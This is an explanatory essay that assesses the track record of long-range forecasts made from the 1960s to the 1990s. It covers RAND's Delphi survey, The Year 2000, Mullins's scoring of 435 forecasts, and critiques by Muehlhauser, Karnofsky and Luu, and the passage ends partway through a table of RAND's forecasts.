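# How well long-range forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s held up

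## The forecasts, their methods and how they can be scored

Long-range forecasting means predicting what the world, or part of it, will be like ten or more years ahead. Planners have always had to guess at the distant future when they build dams, cities or weapons. In the 1960s, research institutes began to study forecasting itself, naming their methods and publishing their results. Most of their forecasts looked 20 to 35 years ahead, often to the year 2000. Nearly all the target dates have now passed, so the forecasts can be compared with what happened.

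The first large exercise came from RAND, an American research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) collected the opinions of 82 experts on developments up to fifty years away. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, published *The Year 2000*. Luke Muehlhauser (2017), who examined some of its technology forecasts, counts it among the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. Kahn and Wiener set out their approach in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus* that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences devoted to its Commission on the Year 2000.

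Japan's government began a series of national surveys in 1971. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and businesspeople, published *The Limits to Growth*. In this study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Meadows, Meadows and colleagues used a computer model to project the world economy and population to 2100. The United Nations, the OECD (the club of rich industrial countries) and the US government then produced their own studies, and in the 1990s several European governments adopted the Japanese approach.

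| Body and document | Date | Target year | Main method | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, Gordon and Helmer | 1964 | 1984 and 2000, with a sketch of 2100 | Delphi survey | Science, population, automation, space, war, weapons |
| Hudson Institute, *The Year 2000* | 1967 | 2000 | Trend extrapolation, scenarios | Technology, economies, world politics |
| Japan, national technology surveys | From 1971, about every five years | About 30 years ahead | Delphi survey | Science and technology |
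| Club of Rome, Meadows and colleagues | 1972 | 2100 | Computer model | Population, food, industry, resources, pollution |
| United Nations, *The Future of the World Economy* | 1977 | 2000 | Computer model | Growth and development |
| OECD, *Interfutures* | 1979 | 2000 | Scenarios | Rich countries and their relations with poor ones |
| US government, *Global 2000* | 1980 | 2000 | Trend extrapolation, computer models | Population, resources, environment |
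| German, French and British foresight programmes | 1990s | About 2015 to 2025 | Mostly Delphi surveys | Science and technology |

### Four methods

In a Delphi survey, organisers question the same experts two or more times and show them the group's earlier answers between rounds. RAND researchers devised the procedure in the early 1950s for a military problem. As Brown recounts in *Delphi Process* (1968), seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. Their highest and lowest answers differed by a factor of about 100 in the first round and about 3 in the last.

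Brown explains the steps with a simplified question from the 1964 study: how many people will there be in the world in 2000?

1. Each expert writes down an estimate and rates his or her own competence on the question. The organisers work out the median and the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers.
2. The experts see both figures, revise their estimates if they wish, and give reasons. Those with low estimates pointed to birth control, rising prosperity, education in poor countries, and deaths from war and disease. Those with high estimates pointed to medical advances, resistance to birth control and better farming.
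3. The experts read a summary of the reasons and criticise the ones that fail to convince them. At this stage they expected the world death rate to fall from 19 per 1,000 to between 10 and 17, and the birth rate to fall from 36 per 1,000 to between 15 and 26.
4. The experts read the counter-arguments and give a final estimate. The median of these is the group's answer.

Gordon and Helmer mostly wanted dates, so they varied the procedure. Their science panel proposed inventions and breakthroughs that it thought both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, and the organisers reduced these to 49 items. Each expert then spread probabilities over a set of future periods, and the organisers worked out the year by which that expert gave the item an even chance. For the widespread use of drugs that change personality, the panel's median year was 2050 at first, then 2000, then 1983. This shift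 may not have come from argument among the experts, because the organisers had reworded the question and the panel's membership had changed along the way. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture about the cause.

The median of a group's estimates is at least as close to the truth as half the group, because everyone on the far side of the median from the truth is at least as far off. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, calls this a near-tautology and goes on to test whether feedback adds anything. In ten experiments, groups of students answered about 350 almanac questions. Anonymous feedback improved the group's estimates more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them worse, which Dalkey attributes to dominant talkers, irrelevant chatter and pressure to conform. Brown reports that in an earlier RAND trial, feedback narrowed the range of answers but left the median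 no more accurate than that of a control group that had simply answered twice. Both studies used questions whose answers were already in reference books, so they are weak evidence about how well a panel can forecast events three decades away.

According to the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, Helmer considered the exercise useful even when a panel split into two camps, because it brought out the reasoning behind each position.

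Trend extrapolation is a much simpler method, in which the forecaster assumes that a measured series will keep growing as it has. A quantity growing at rate *g* for *t* years multiplies by (1 + *g*)^*t*, so small differences in the rate matter a great deal over a generation. A population growing at 2 per cent a year multiplies by 1.92 in 33 years, and one growing at 1.5 per cent by 1.63. The oceanographer Roger Revelle gave an example in Daedalus. Carbon dioxide in the air was rising by about a quarter of one per cent a year, so by 2000 there would be about 25 per cent more of it than in 1900. That forecast requires no theory of the climate. Revelle put the effect on temperature at a different level of forecasting, because it depended on causes that scientists did not fully understand. On one account the air would warm by a few tenths of a degree, and on another by three or four degrees.

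Extrapolation still rests on a core assumption, a belief about the wider world that a forecaster usually adopts before choosing a method. The assumption is that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it. Daniel Bell, the sociologist who chaired the Commission on the Year 2000, had come to distrust extrapolation for anything except "the barest kind of baseline". But a baseline is useful as a simple forecast, such as "the trend continues", that a more elaborate forecast has to beat to be considered skilful.

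A computer model is meant to capture how trends affect each other, which extrapolation leaves out. Meadows and colleagues began by listing the causal links between population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. They quantified each link, using global data where they had it, and had a computer calculate all the links together, step by step, from 1900 to 2100. They then varied the assumptions and tried out policies to see how the results changed. Many of the links form loops. For example, more people means less food per head, which raises the death rate and slows population growth. A model can therefore produce a reversal that no extrapolation of a single series would show. However, it depends on many assumed relationships, some of which the modellers knew only roughly.

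A scenario is the weakest claim, because its author describes one possible future under stated assumptions without saying that it will happen. Kahn and Wiener started from thirteen long-term trends that they expected to continue, including population growth, urbanisation and the accumulation of scientific knowledge. They projected measurable quantities such as national output, and combined the trends and projections into a "surprise-free" projection, which seemed to them less surprising than any other specific possibility. They described eight variations on this "Standard World": two with more cooperation between countries, three in which countries turned inward, and three with more disorder.

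### Predictions, conditional forecasts and scenarios

Few of these forecasters would have said they were predicting the future. Gordon and Helmer used "forecasting" to mean mapping out possible futures and "predicting" to mean naming a single one. Bell described the Commission's work as "not an effort to 'predict' the future" (quoted in American Scientist, 1998) but as a sketch of what different choices would lead to. Meadows and colleagues wrote that their graphs showed how the world system tends to behave and should not be read for exact values in particular years.

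A prediction commits its author to an event by a date, whereas a conditional forecast holds only if named inputs, such as economic growth or emissions, turn out as assumed. If they do not, the outcome by itself neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. RAND's weapons panel made conditional forecasts of when each weapon would be ready, one under existing policy and one under a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel thought a crash programme would cut the wait at least in half. In the last round the organisers asked for a single date with no condition attached, so each expert also had to guess whether the government would launch such a programme. Gordon and Helmer found that the precision of the answers, measured by how tightly the panel's dates clustered, then fell by 30 per cent at the median, which is a rough early measure of how much uncertainty politics adds to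 that of engineering.

The forecasters did not always keep to their own distinction. Gordon and Helmer's chapter on the world of 2000 is in the plain future tense. Kahn and Wiener wrote of frameworks for speculation, but they also listed a hundred areas in which they thought innovation would "almost certainly occur". Time's *The Futurists* (1966) went further, reporting that 82 scientists had agreed there would be a permanent lunar base long before 2000. But 82 was the number of respondents across all six panels, and each panel returned on average fewer than 15 questionnaires a round.

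It seems fairest to score a document sentence by sentence. A disclaimer in the preface should not decide how the whole document is scored. An unqualified statement about a date counts as a prediction. A conditional statement can be scored only after checking its inputs. Scenarios are harder to score, but one can at least check whether the set of scenarios covered what happened.

None of this measures how useful a forecast was. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, proposes judging forecasts by how well they help planners distinguish genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. The political scientist Fred Iklé argued in *Daedalus* that guiding predictions are meant to help people choose, and that nobody can reconstruct what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A warning may also turn out false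 because people acted on it.

### Classes of error

Some forecasts fail because of a technical error, meaning that the forecaster misjudged whether, or how soon, a technology could be made to work. For example, RAND's science panel gave limited control of regional weather an even chance by 1990, but no one has learned to do it dependably. Others fail because of a background shift, meaning a change in the economy, politics, law, prices, population or public attitudes that the forecast did not assume. RAND's summary for 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon. Astronauts reached the Moon in 1969, but the United States then stopped paying for the flights.

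Kahn and Wiener came close to listing background shifts in advance. Their surprise-free projection excluded major changes in the established countries caused by war, revolution, famine, despotism, natural disaster, depression or economic stagnation. They added that it would be very surprising if 33 years passed without many political and technological surprises.

An overtaken technology is one that never spread because something else met the same need. For example, RAND's automation panel considered newspapers that would be sent by facsimile and printed in the home. People did come to get their news at home by wire, but on screens. The forecast was partly right, so it needs a class separate from successes and failures.

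The forecasts in the remaining class are too vague to score. They distort the realization rate, which is the share of forecasts that assessors judge to have come true in full or in part. A lenient assessor can count nearly all the vague forecasts as realized, a strict one can count them as failed, and excluding them changes the sample.

An assessor cannot always tell from the outcome whether a forecast failed because of a technical error or a background shift. For example, an assessor might mark a forecast of "economically useful desalination of sea water", the earliest item on the science panel's list, as wrong because desalination was "too costly", which could describe either kind of failure. Suppose the forecast assumed that a plant would use 10 units of energy per cubic metre of water at 2 cents a unit, for an energy cost of 20 cents (the figures are invented). If engineers never got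 below 20 units, the cost is 40 cents and the error is technical. If they reached 10 units but the price of energy doubled, the cost is also 40 cents, but the error is a background shift.

### Three ways to find the cause

The most direct approach is to ask the assessors why an item failed. This works for any forecast, including those without numbers. But "too costly" is still an ambiguous answer, and the approach relies on the assessors' judgment in hindsight. Some of them may have worked on the technology and prefer to blame the budget rather than the idea.

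When a forecast quantity is a sum or product of other quantities, its error can be split arithmetically. Suppose the desalination plant was forecast to use 10 units of energy at 2 cents each but used 15 units at 3 cents. The cost is 45 cents instead of 20, an error of 25. The five extra units at the old price account for 10 cents, and the extra cent on each of the original 10 units accounts for another 10. The last 5 cents come from the two changes together, and there is no single correct way to divide them. This method works well for population forecasts, because growth is births minus deaths, plus net migration for a single country. However, the split does not explain why a component went wrong. For example, a rise in energy prices may have led engineers to build a more efficient plant.

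For a computer model there is a third option, which is to run it again with the inputs that actually occurred. Write *F* for the model, *a* for the inputs its authors assumed, *r* for the real ones and *y* for the outcome. Then

*F*(*a*) − *y* = [*F*(*a*) − *F*(*r*)] + [*F*(*r*) − *y*].

The first bracket is the error from wrong inputs, and the second is the error that remains when the inputs are right. If a model forecast energy use of 10, the outcome was 7, and a rerun with actual economic growth gives 7.5, then 2.5 of the 3 units of error came from the growth assumption and 0.5 from the model. Such a rerun is the cleanest test of a conditional forecast, but it requires a model that still runs. The remaining error must also be labelled carefully, because it may come from the modelled behaviour of consumers as easily as from the modelled technology. The two parts can have opposite signs,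 so a forecast may look good because its errors cancelled out.

### Why old forecasts teach less than hoped

In 2019 Muehlhauser studied this record for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises, and his reasons apply to most of the evidence on the subject.

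The first problem is vague wording. One of his examples is the RAND statement that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. This could mean a universal vaccine, which does not exist, or wide delivery of vaccines against several common diseases, which was largely true by 2000. It could even mean a single vaccine against several diseases, and children were already getting a combined shot against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus when the panel met. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, partly because they feared legalistic wording would put respondents off.

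By contrast, a forecast from 1980 can be scored. It predicted that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion, so the forecast was 3 or 4 per cent too high. The choice of measure still matters, because most of those people were already alive in 1975. As a share of the growth that the forecasters had to predict, the error was about a tenth.

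Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Open Philanthropy cites a 1967 forecast that there would be 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The two available sources for the true number disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Another complaint is that forecasters rarely stated their confidence. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50 per cent confidence and badly if they claimed 90. Without such numbers, nobody can measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. RAND's study is a partial exception, and shows how the information gets lost. Its science panel's median date for an even chance of general immunization was 1994. Several panels also gave dates for 90 per cent confidence, which were typically 1.8 times as far in the future. At that ratio, the science panel's 90 per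 cent date for general immunization would have been about 2018. The chapter on 2000 nevertheless lists it as something that will be available.

Most old forecasts also lack a baseline, so it is hard to tell whether the forecaster was skilled or the questions were easy. Anyone can build a good record by forecasting that the world's population will exceed some very low number. Usable comparisons are scarce, as Muehlhauser says, but some exist. In 1967 Kahn and Wiener noted that a naive projection would put world population at about 7.2 billion in 2000, and they forecast 6.4 billion themselves. The naive figure was wrong by more than a billion and theirs by less than 0.3 billion, so on this question at least, their judgment improved on the naive projection.

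Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. Few of the exercises came with a plan to check the results, and Muehlhauser found no sign that the sponsors of even the most prominent ones ever checked. Forecasters seldom competed on the same questions. The weak incentives probably made them less careful, though nobody has measured by how much.

The last problem is working out why one method has a better record than another. The reason may be the method, the people who used it, or the questions they chose. Random assignment would separate these causes, and a few trials have used it. Brown describes one in which Robert Campbell split two business seminars at random. The students who used Delphi forecast 16 economic series more accurately than those who used conventional methods, but the forecasts were for the first quarter of 1966, a few months ahead at most. Muehlhauser found no study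 with comparable controls for a large and varied set of forecasts made ten or more years ahead.

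## Studies that score hundreds of forecasts together

Famous hits and misses are poor evidence about forecasters in general, because people remember the striking ones. Some researchers have instead collected hundreds of forecasts from many documents and scored them by one rule. Muehlhauser commissioned one such study from Bryce Space and Technology, an American consultancy. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts and counted 152 of them (35 per cent) as successes. Whether that is a good record depends on what counted as a success and how hard the forecasts were to get right.

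### From 769 forecasts to 435 verdicts

Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents for their rigour and their relevance to its work. One of them only quoted other people's forecasts, so Mullins dropped it. Her team extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16 and set eight aside as unscorable. They then looked for evidence of whether and when each event had happened, preferably from two independent sources. They found it for 435 forecasts, 57 per cent of the remaining 761. For the rest, they ran out of time or the data were too poor, so the sample probably over-represents things that somebody was already measuring.

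The team gave loose words fixed meanings. "Several" meant four to ten, "substantial" growth meant more than 30 per cent, and "likely" meant that the event would happen. They excluded forecasts that something "may" or "could" happen. Even so, 41 per cent of the verdicts required at least moderate interpretation.

A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1967 about 2000, for example, has a horizon of 33 years, so the event could happen about ten years early or late, between roughly 1990 and 2010. A ten-year forecast was allowed only three years on either side. Where the forecasters had named a range of dates, the team used that range.

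These are the results for the documents with at least 15 checked forecasts. The percentages follow from Mullins's counts.

| Document | Method | Hits | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, *Outlook for Space* (1975) | Quantitative trends | 19 of 28 | 68% |
| UN, urban and rural population (1969) | Quantitative trends | 17 of 40 | 43% |
| NASA, *A Forecast of Space Technology* (1976) | Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% |
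| UN, world economy to 2000 (1990) | Models | 15 of 38 | 39% |
| Hudson Institute, *The Year 2000* (1967) | Scenarios | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| US government, *Global 2000* (1980) | Models | 18 of 49 | 37% |
| Workshop on Alternative Energy Strategies (1977) | Scenarios | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, IPCC (1990) | Source analysis, scenarios | 4 of 15 | 27% |
| UN, *The Future of the World Economy* (1977) | Models | 4 of 16 | 25% |
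| OECD, *Interfutures* (1979) | Scenarios | 19 of 76 | 25% |
| RAND (1964) | Expert panels | 11 of 61 | 18% |

The other five documents supplied 24 forecasts between them. One, a study of American farming, scored seven out of seven, but the team had found 38 usable forecasts in it and checked only those seven.

Mullins also grouped the forecasts by method and by subject.

| Group | Hits | Rate | Documents |
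|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | | | |
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios and gaming | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert panels | 10 of 61 | 16% | 1 |
| **Subject** | | | |
| Population | 56 of 135 | 41% | 11 |
| Natural resources | 10 of 25 | 40% | 3 |
| Technology | 47 of 128 | 37% | 12 |
| Energy | 10 of 32 | 31% | 3 |
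| Environment | 7 of 24 | 29% | 3 |
| Economy | 17 of 91 | 19% | 8 |

The published figures are not entirely consistent. The hits add up to 152 by document and by method but to 147 by subject, and the lower total would make the overall rate 34 per cent. Mullins gives 16.4 per cent for RAND beside a count of 11 out of 61, which is 18 per cent, and 18 per cent for the economy, where 17 out of 91 rounds to 19. The largest discrepancy is for the IPCC, where she gives 6.7 per cent, or one hit in 15, beside a count of four. At least three of the IPCC's forecasts are marked as hits in her database, so the percentage is probably the mistake. These discrepancies don't change the broad picture, but differences of a few percentage points between groups are not meaningful.

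### A rule about timing

In a 2019 post for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser says he thinks nobody should draw major conclusions from Mullins's study, partly because Mullins read every forecast as a claim that an event would first happen in about a certain year. This works for a forecast of the first Moon landing, but much less well for a forecast of a quantity, which can pass the forecast level early and keep going, or reach it late despite staying close throughout.

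For example, *The Limits to Growth* put world population at about 7 billion in 2002. The actual population was 6.3 billion that year and didn't reach 7 billion until 2011. The forecast still counted as a hit because its horizon was 30 years, which extended the scoring window to 2011. The IPCC forecast that the air would contain 375 to 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2010. The actual level was 389, but the forecast counted as a miss because the level had first entered that range in 2003, a year before the window opened.

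The rule can also score parts of a single projection differently. *Global 2000* forecast that poor countries would have 5 billion people in 2000. They reached that number in 2001, which counted as a hit. The same projection included the world's birth, death, fertility and population growth rates for 2000. All four had fallen to the projected levels by 1991, so they counted as misses. One could fairly call this projection good or poor, but its score depends mostly on how many of its figures the team happened to extract.

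Mullins's team also recorded, in a separate column, how fully each forecast had come true in its target year. The team scored at least six forecasts as misses even though it recorded them as fully realized, and at least four as hits even though it recorded them as "not realized at all". Because these errors run in both directions, it is hard to say whether a better rule would give a rate above or below 35 per cent.

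The correct forecasts also vary widely in difficulty. NASA forecast that its spacecraft would send home more data between 1975 and 2000 than in 1974. In 1990 the UN forecast that most of the world's undernourished people would still be in Asia ten years later. Each of these counts as much as a correct forecast of when a new technology would appear.

### Does accuracy fall with distance?

According to Mullins, forecasts did not become less accurate as they looked further ahead. The hit rate was 34 per cent for forecasts of ten years, 33 per cent for those of 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent for longer ones. However, the window for a hit widened with the horizon, so the more distant forecasts had an easier test.

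Mullins's own figures make it possible to allow for this. For a horizon of *t* years, the window is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide, counting the target year itself. She assumed that the event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, which is the longest horizon in the trimmed sample (36 years) plus the largest error (23 years). The chance that a random date would score a hit is therefore

(1 + 0.6*t*) / 59.

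This gives 12 per cent at ten years, 27 per cent at 25 years and 35 per cent at 33 years. The comparison below averages the chances within each group.

| Horizon | Hits | Hit rate | Random date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 17% |
| Over 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 31% |

On these figures, the ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as random dates, while those of more than 20 years did only slightly better than random. The comparison is rough, because some forecasters named their own ranges and the groups differ in subject, but it leaves no reason to think that accuracy is unaffected by how far ahead a forecast looks. Among events that did happen, the shortest-range forecasts also missed by about three years less on average than the longest-range ones, although a gap that size could be chance in a sample this small.

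A similar problem affects another of Mullins's findings, that forecasters were as likely to name too late a date as too early a one. She could measure an error in years only for the 236 forecasts, of the 423 in her statistical tests, whose events had happened. Some of the other 187 were quantities that had moved the wrong way or had passed the forecast level before anyone made the forecast, so they can't be called late. But many were technologies that nobody had built by 2018, and their forecasters had certainly named too early a date. Among the RAND panels' forecasts, the 19 events that happened came about six years sooner than forecast on average, but about twice as many did not happen at all.

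### Better than a guess?

Mullins's test does not support her first key finding, that every method gave more accurate predictions than uninformed guesses. She assumed that each method was at least as good as a random date, which would score 21 per cent, and treated this as confirmed unless she found strong evidence against it. Expert panels therefore passed the main test even though they scored 17 per cent, below the random rate. In an appendix, with slightly different counts, they scored 15 per cent. A method as good as guessing would do that badly only about 4 per cent of the time, so by the usual standard they failed.

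Forecasts based on quantitative trends, qualitative trends, models and scenarios clearly beat the 21 per cent rate for random dates. But Muehlhauser does not find this baseline convincing, and it has errors in both directions. Mullins averaged the chance of a hit over all horizons from one year to 36, although every forecast looked at least ten years ahead and most looked more than 20. This makes the random rate too low. She also assumed that every event would happen at some point in the 59 years, which makes the rate too high, because many never happened.

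Few people plan by picking dates at random, so the more relevant baseline is the assumption that present trends will continue. Nobody has worked out how that assumption would have scored on these 435 items. It might have done well, since extrapolating measured trends had the best success rate of any method in the study with a sizeable sample. Models and scenarios took far more effort and scored lower, but they were used to answer different questions, which may fully explain the gap.

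### Methods, subjects and documents

Mullins concluded that forecasts from trends are more accurate than forecasts from expert opinion. Accuracy was 48 per cent for forecasts from quantitative trends and 16 per cent for those from expert opinion. If the methods were equally good and every forecast were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in ten thousand tries.

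The "expert opinion" category contains only one document, RAND's 1964 survey, and "qualitative trends" contains only one, from NASA. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of asking experts from the effects of RAND's particular panel, date and subjects. Many of the dates in RAND's survey were also ones by which the panel gave an event an even chance of happening. Mullins's rules exclude any forecast with a stated probability between 40 and 60 per cent, so those items arguably should not have been in the sample.

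When several documents used the same method, their scores differed a great deal. Of the three that used quantitative trends, two scored 68 and 43 per cent, and the third, a UN agricultural study, scored two out of ten. The poor result for scenarios comes largely from *Interfutures*, which supplied 76 of the 133 forecasts. Without it, scenarios scored 37 per cent, about the same as models.

The same is true of subjects. Technology forecasts scored 37 per cent overall. If all the forecasts in the two NASA documents count as technology, they make up 65 of the 128 in that category, and 52 per cent of them were hits, compared with about 21 per cent of the rest. NASA's forecasters worked on the technologies they wrote about, and their employer decided which ones to fund. Both would help their accuracy, but the scores can't be used to tell which helped more.

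Mullins tried to combine method, subject, horizon and place of origin into a formula for predicting accuracy, and reported that no formula worked. But she counted a formula as working only if it explained at least 80 per cent of the variation in the errors, which is a very high threshold. A weaker relationship could still be real and useful.

### Why other studies report different rates

Mullins's study grew out of earlier work on technology forecasts alone. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only its method and its horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. According to Mullins's summary, technology forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones. Her own study found no effect of horizon, but it covered only forecasts of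 ten years or more, so the two results are compatible. Accuracy may fall steeply in the first decade and slowly afterwards.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they could not explain the difference from their data. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports a similar pattern for the hundred innovations in *The Year 2000*. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely overall, but about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication. In a 2018 study of military technology, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the world of roughly 2020. They judged overall accuracy to be quite high, and found that forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than forecasts about physical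 effects, such as those of weapons.

A study's overall rate depends heavily on how many of its forecasts concern computing. Mullins's sample includes many forecasts of crop yields, birth rates and shares of world output, and nearly half of its technology forecasts come from RAND and other documents outside NASA. Kott and Perconti studied only military technology, where equipment often takes decades to go from design to service. Much of what armies used in 2020 was already being designed in the 1990s.

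The scoring rules also differ. Albright's panel counted an innovation as on time if it had arrived by the end of the century, however early, but under Mullins's rule an early arrival could be a miss. This may partly explain why *The Year 2000* scored only 38 per cent in her study, although she also used a different and smaller set of its forecasts. Even with a strict window, scoring involves a lot of judgment. For example, the book predicted that storing and retrieving information would be a "runaway revolutionary process" by 1982, and her team counted this as exactly on time because the internet's communication rules date from that year.

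### Karnofsky and Luu

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, published the essay "The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine". He was answering the objection that people have always been hopeless at predicting the distant future, so nobody should act on such predictions now. He had researchers score the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In his view, Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's was somewhere in the middle and Heinlein's was poor. He chose them because they were the leading names in their field, which reduces the risk of picking people who are famous because they were right.

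The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion from a different sample. Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded every prediction that was old enough and clear enough to assess. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Others on the list made predictions that were too vague to grade or set too far in the future.

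Kurzweil claims that 86 per cent of his predictions were right, counting 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu graded the list that Kurzweil's admirers cite for this claim and scored it at 7 per cent. A gap that wide has more to do with the graders than with Kurzweil's foresight, and it is the best argument for fixed grading rules like Mullins's, despite their faults.

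Luu accuses futurists of "rounding up", or interpreting the evidence to suit their theory, and says that some current writers on the long-term future do it too. For example, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. It had actually been rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up, which is weak evidence about how long people can live.

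Luu scored famous futurists, who made their names with bold claims, so the results may not apply to government demographers or NASA engineers. The scores also have no baseline for how hard the predictions were. Getting 10 per cent right would be impressive if everyone had thought the predictions had a 1 per cent chance. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, but mostly by making very cautious predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones.

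Karnofsky's evidence is also weak, because three writers are a small sample and one good record among them could be luck. If one of the three did well, long-range prediction is not hopeless, but that modest conclusion does not help a reader decide whom to believe today.

In Luu's comparison, the people with better records, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50 per cent, and the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their fields in depth and tended to learn from their mistakes. The people with poor records usually applied one big idea to everything. Luu picked the better forecasters from memory, knowing that they had done well, and says that this may have biased the comparison. Still, NASA's good scores in Mullins's study fit the same explanation.

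The argument may be partly about a badly posed question. When Muehlhauser's post appeared on the forum LessWrong as *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, one reader objected that people keep asking this as a yes-or-no question about forecasting in general. The reader suggested testing how well well-calibrated people forecast the specific things one cares about. Rates in a single study ranged from 18 to 68 per cent across the larger documents, so an overall average is not very informative.

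### What the scores show about causes

If background shifts spoil long-range forecasts more than technical errors do, economic forecasts should do worse than technology forecasts. They did in Mullins's study, where 19 per cent of economic forecasts succeeded, compared with 37 per cent of technology forecasts. This only hints that background shifts matter more, because her database does not record why forecasts missed and there are at least two other explanations for the gap.

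One is the choice of method. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, and most of the rest from models. The other is that some of the misses look like scoring mistakes. In 1990 the UN forecast that output per person in North America would be $17,780 in 2000. The team found that it had already been above $23,000 in 1990, and concluded that the UN must have expected a collapse. Much more likely, the UN was using an earlier year's lower prices. *Global 2000* forecast that world output would grow by 145 per cent between 1975 and 2000, and the team recorded that it had reached that level by 1987. But elsewhere in the database, world output in constant prices rises by only 80 per cent between 1980 and 2000. The 1987 date is probably based on figures that include inflation. If so, the team scored the forecast of real growth as far too low when it may have been too high.

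The notes beside individual verdicts sometimes suggest why a forecast failed. In 1975 NASA forecast how large a certain kind of microwave imaging system would become, and the team scoring it noted that the technology had "developed in a different direction". The technology seems to have been overtaken, but the totals count the forecast only as a miss.

The clearest sign of a background shift is the Soviet Union's share of world output. *The Future of the World Economy* forecast a share of 15.4 per cent in 2000, but the former Soviet republics produced 1.1 per cent. Shares must add up to 100 per cent, so overestimating one region by 14 points means underestimating others. The same document forecast 21 per cent for North America and 6.5 per cent for Japan, and the actual shares were both well above that. Mullins counted these as three separate misses, although they are largely the same error.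 Her statistical tests treat every forecast as independent, so they make the weakness of economic forecasts look more certain than it is.

*Interfutures* expected the Soviet Union and its allies to produce 16 to 20 per cent of world output in 2000, but they produced about 2 per cent. The team's figures go back to 1989, two years before the Soviet Union broke up, and the share never reaches 6 per cent. Although some data for the early years are missing, a good part of the gap probably comes from how the forecasters valued Soviet output, and would have existed even if the Soviet Union had survived.

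## RAND's 1964 survey and the Hudson Institute's The Year 2000

Among the larger documents in Mullins's study, RAND's 1964 survey had the lowest hit rate, at 18 per cent, while *The Year 2000* had a hit rate of 38 per cent. Other people who judged the two documents reached quite different totals. Both contain enough forecasts with dates to check item by item, and there is good evidence about what caused many of the misses.

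### RAND's six panels

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND, seven were RAND consultants and 40 came from outside, including Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The largest professional groups were engineers (20), physical scientists (17), and mathematicians and logicians (14). The list of professions has no category for doctors or biologists, although many of the questions were medical.

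Separate panels dealt with scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each received four questionnaires, about two months apart. Depending on the panel, 36 to 53 per cent of the participants answered only one questionnaire, so the membership changed a good deal between rounds.

Gordon and Helmer reported a median and two quartiles for most items. For "reliable weather forecasts", the median was 1975 and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, were 1972 and 1988. On average, the gap between the quartiles was about as long as the time from the survey to the median date, so an item with a median of 2000 would typically have quartiles of 1988 and 2024. When the organisers repeated a question, the gap usually shrank, and the median reduction was to about five-eighths of the original size.

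The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened. Where Gordon and Helmer showed a median only as a bar on a chart, the table gives an earliest or latest date, inferred from the order of the items or from their summaries of the world predicted for 1984 and 2000.

| Subject | Forecast | Median | Quartiles | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Simple, cheap birth control, such as a pill | 1970 | 1970 to 1983 | The pill went on sale in the US in 1960 |
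| Medicine | Wide, socially accepted use of drugs to change personality | 1983 | 1980 to 2000 | Partly: antidepressants are common, but mainly as treatment for illness |
| Medicine | General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983 to 2000 | No |
| Medicine | Correction of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | 1990 to 2010 | First clear successes in 2000 |
| Weather | Reliable forecasts | 1975 | 1972 to 1988 | Gradual: about one more day of useful range per decade |
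| Weather | Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987 to 2000 | No |
| Space | Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | 1967 to 1970 | 1969 |
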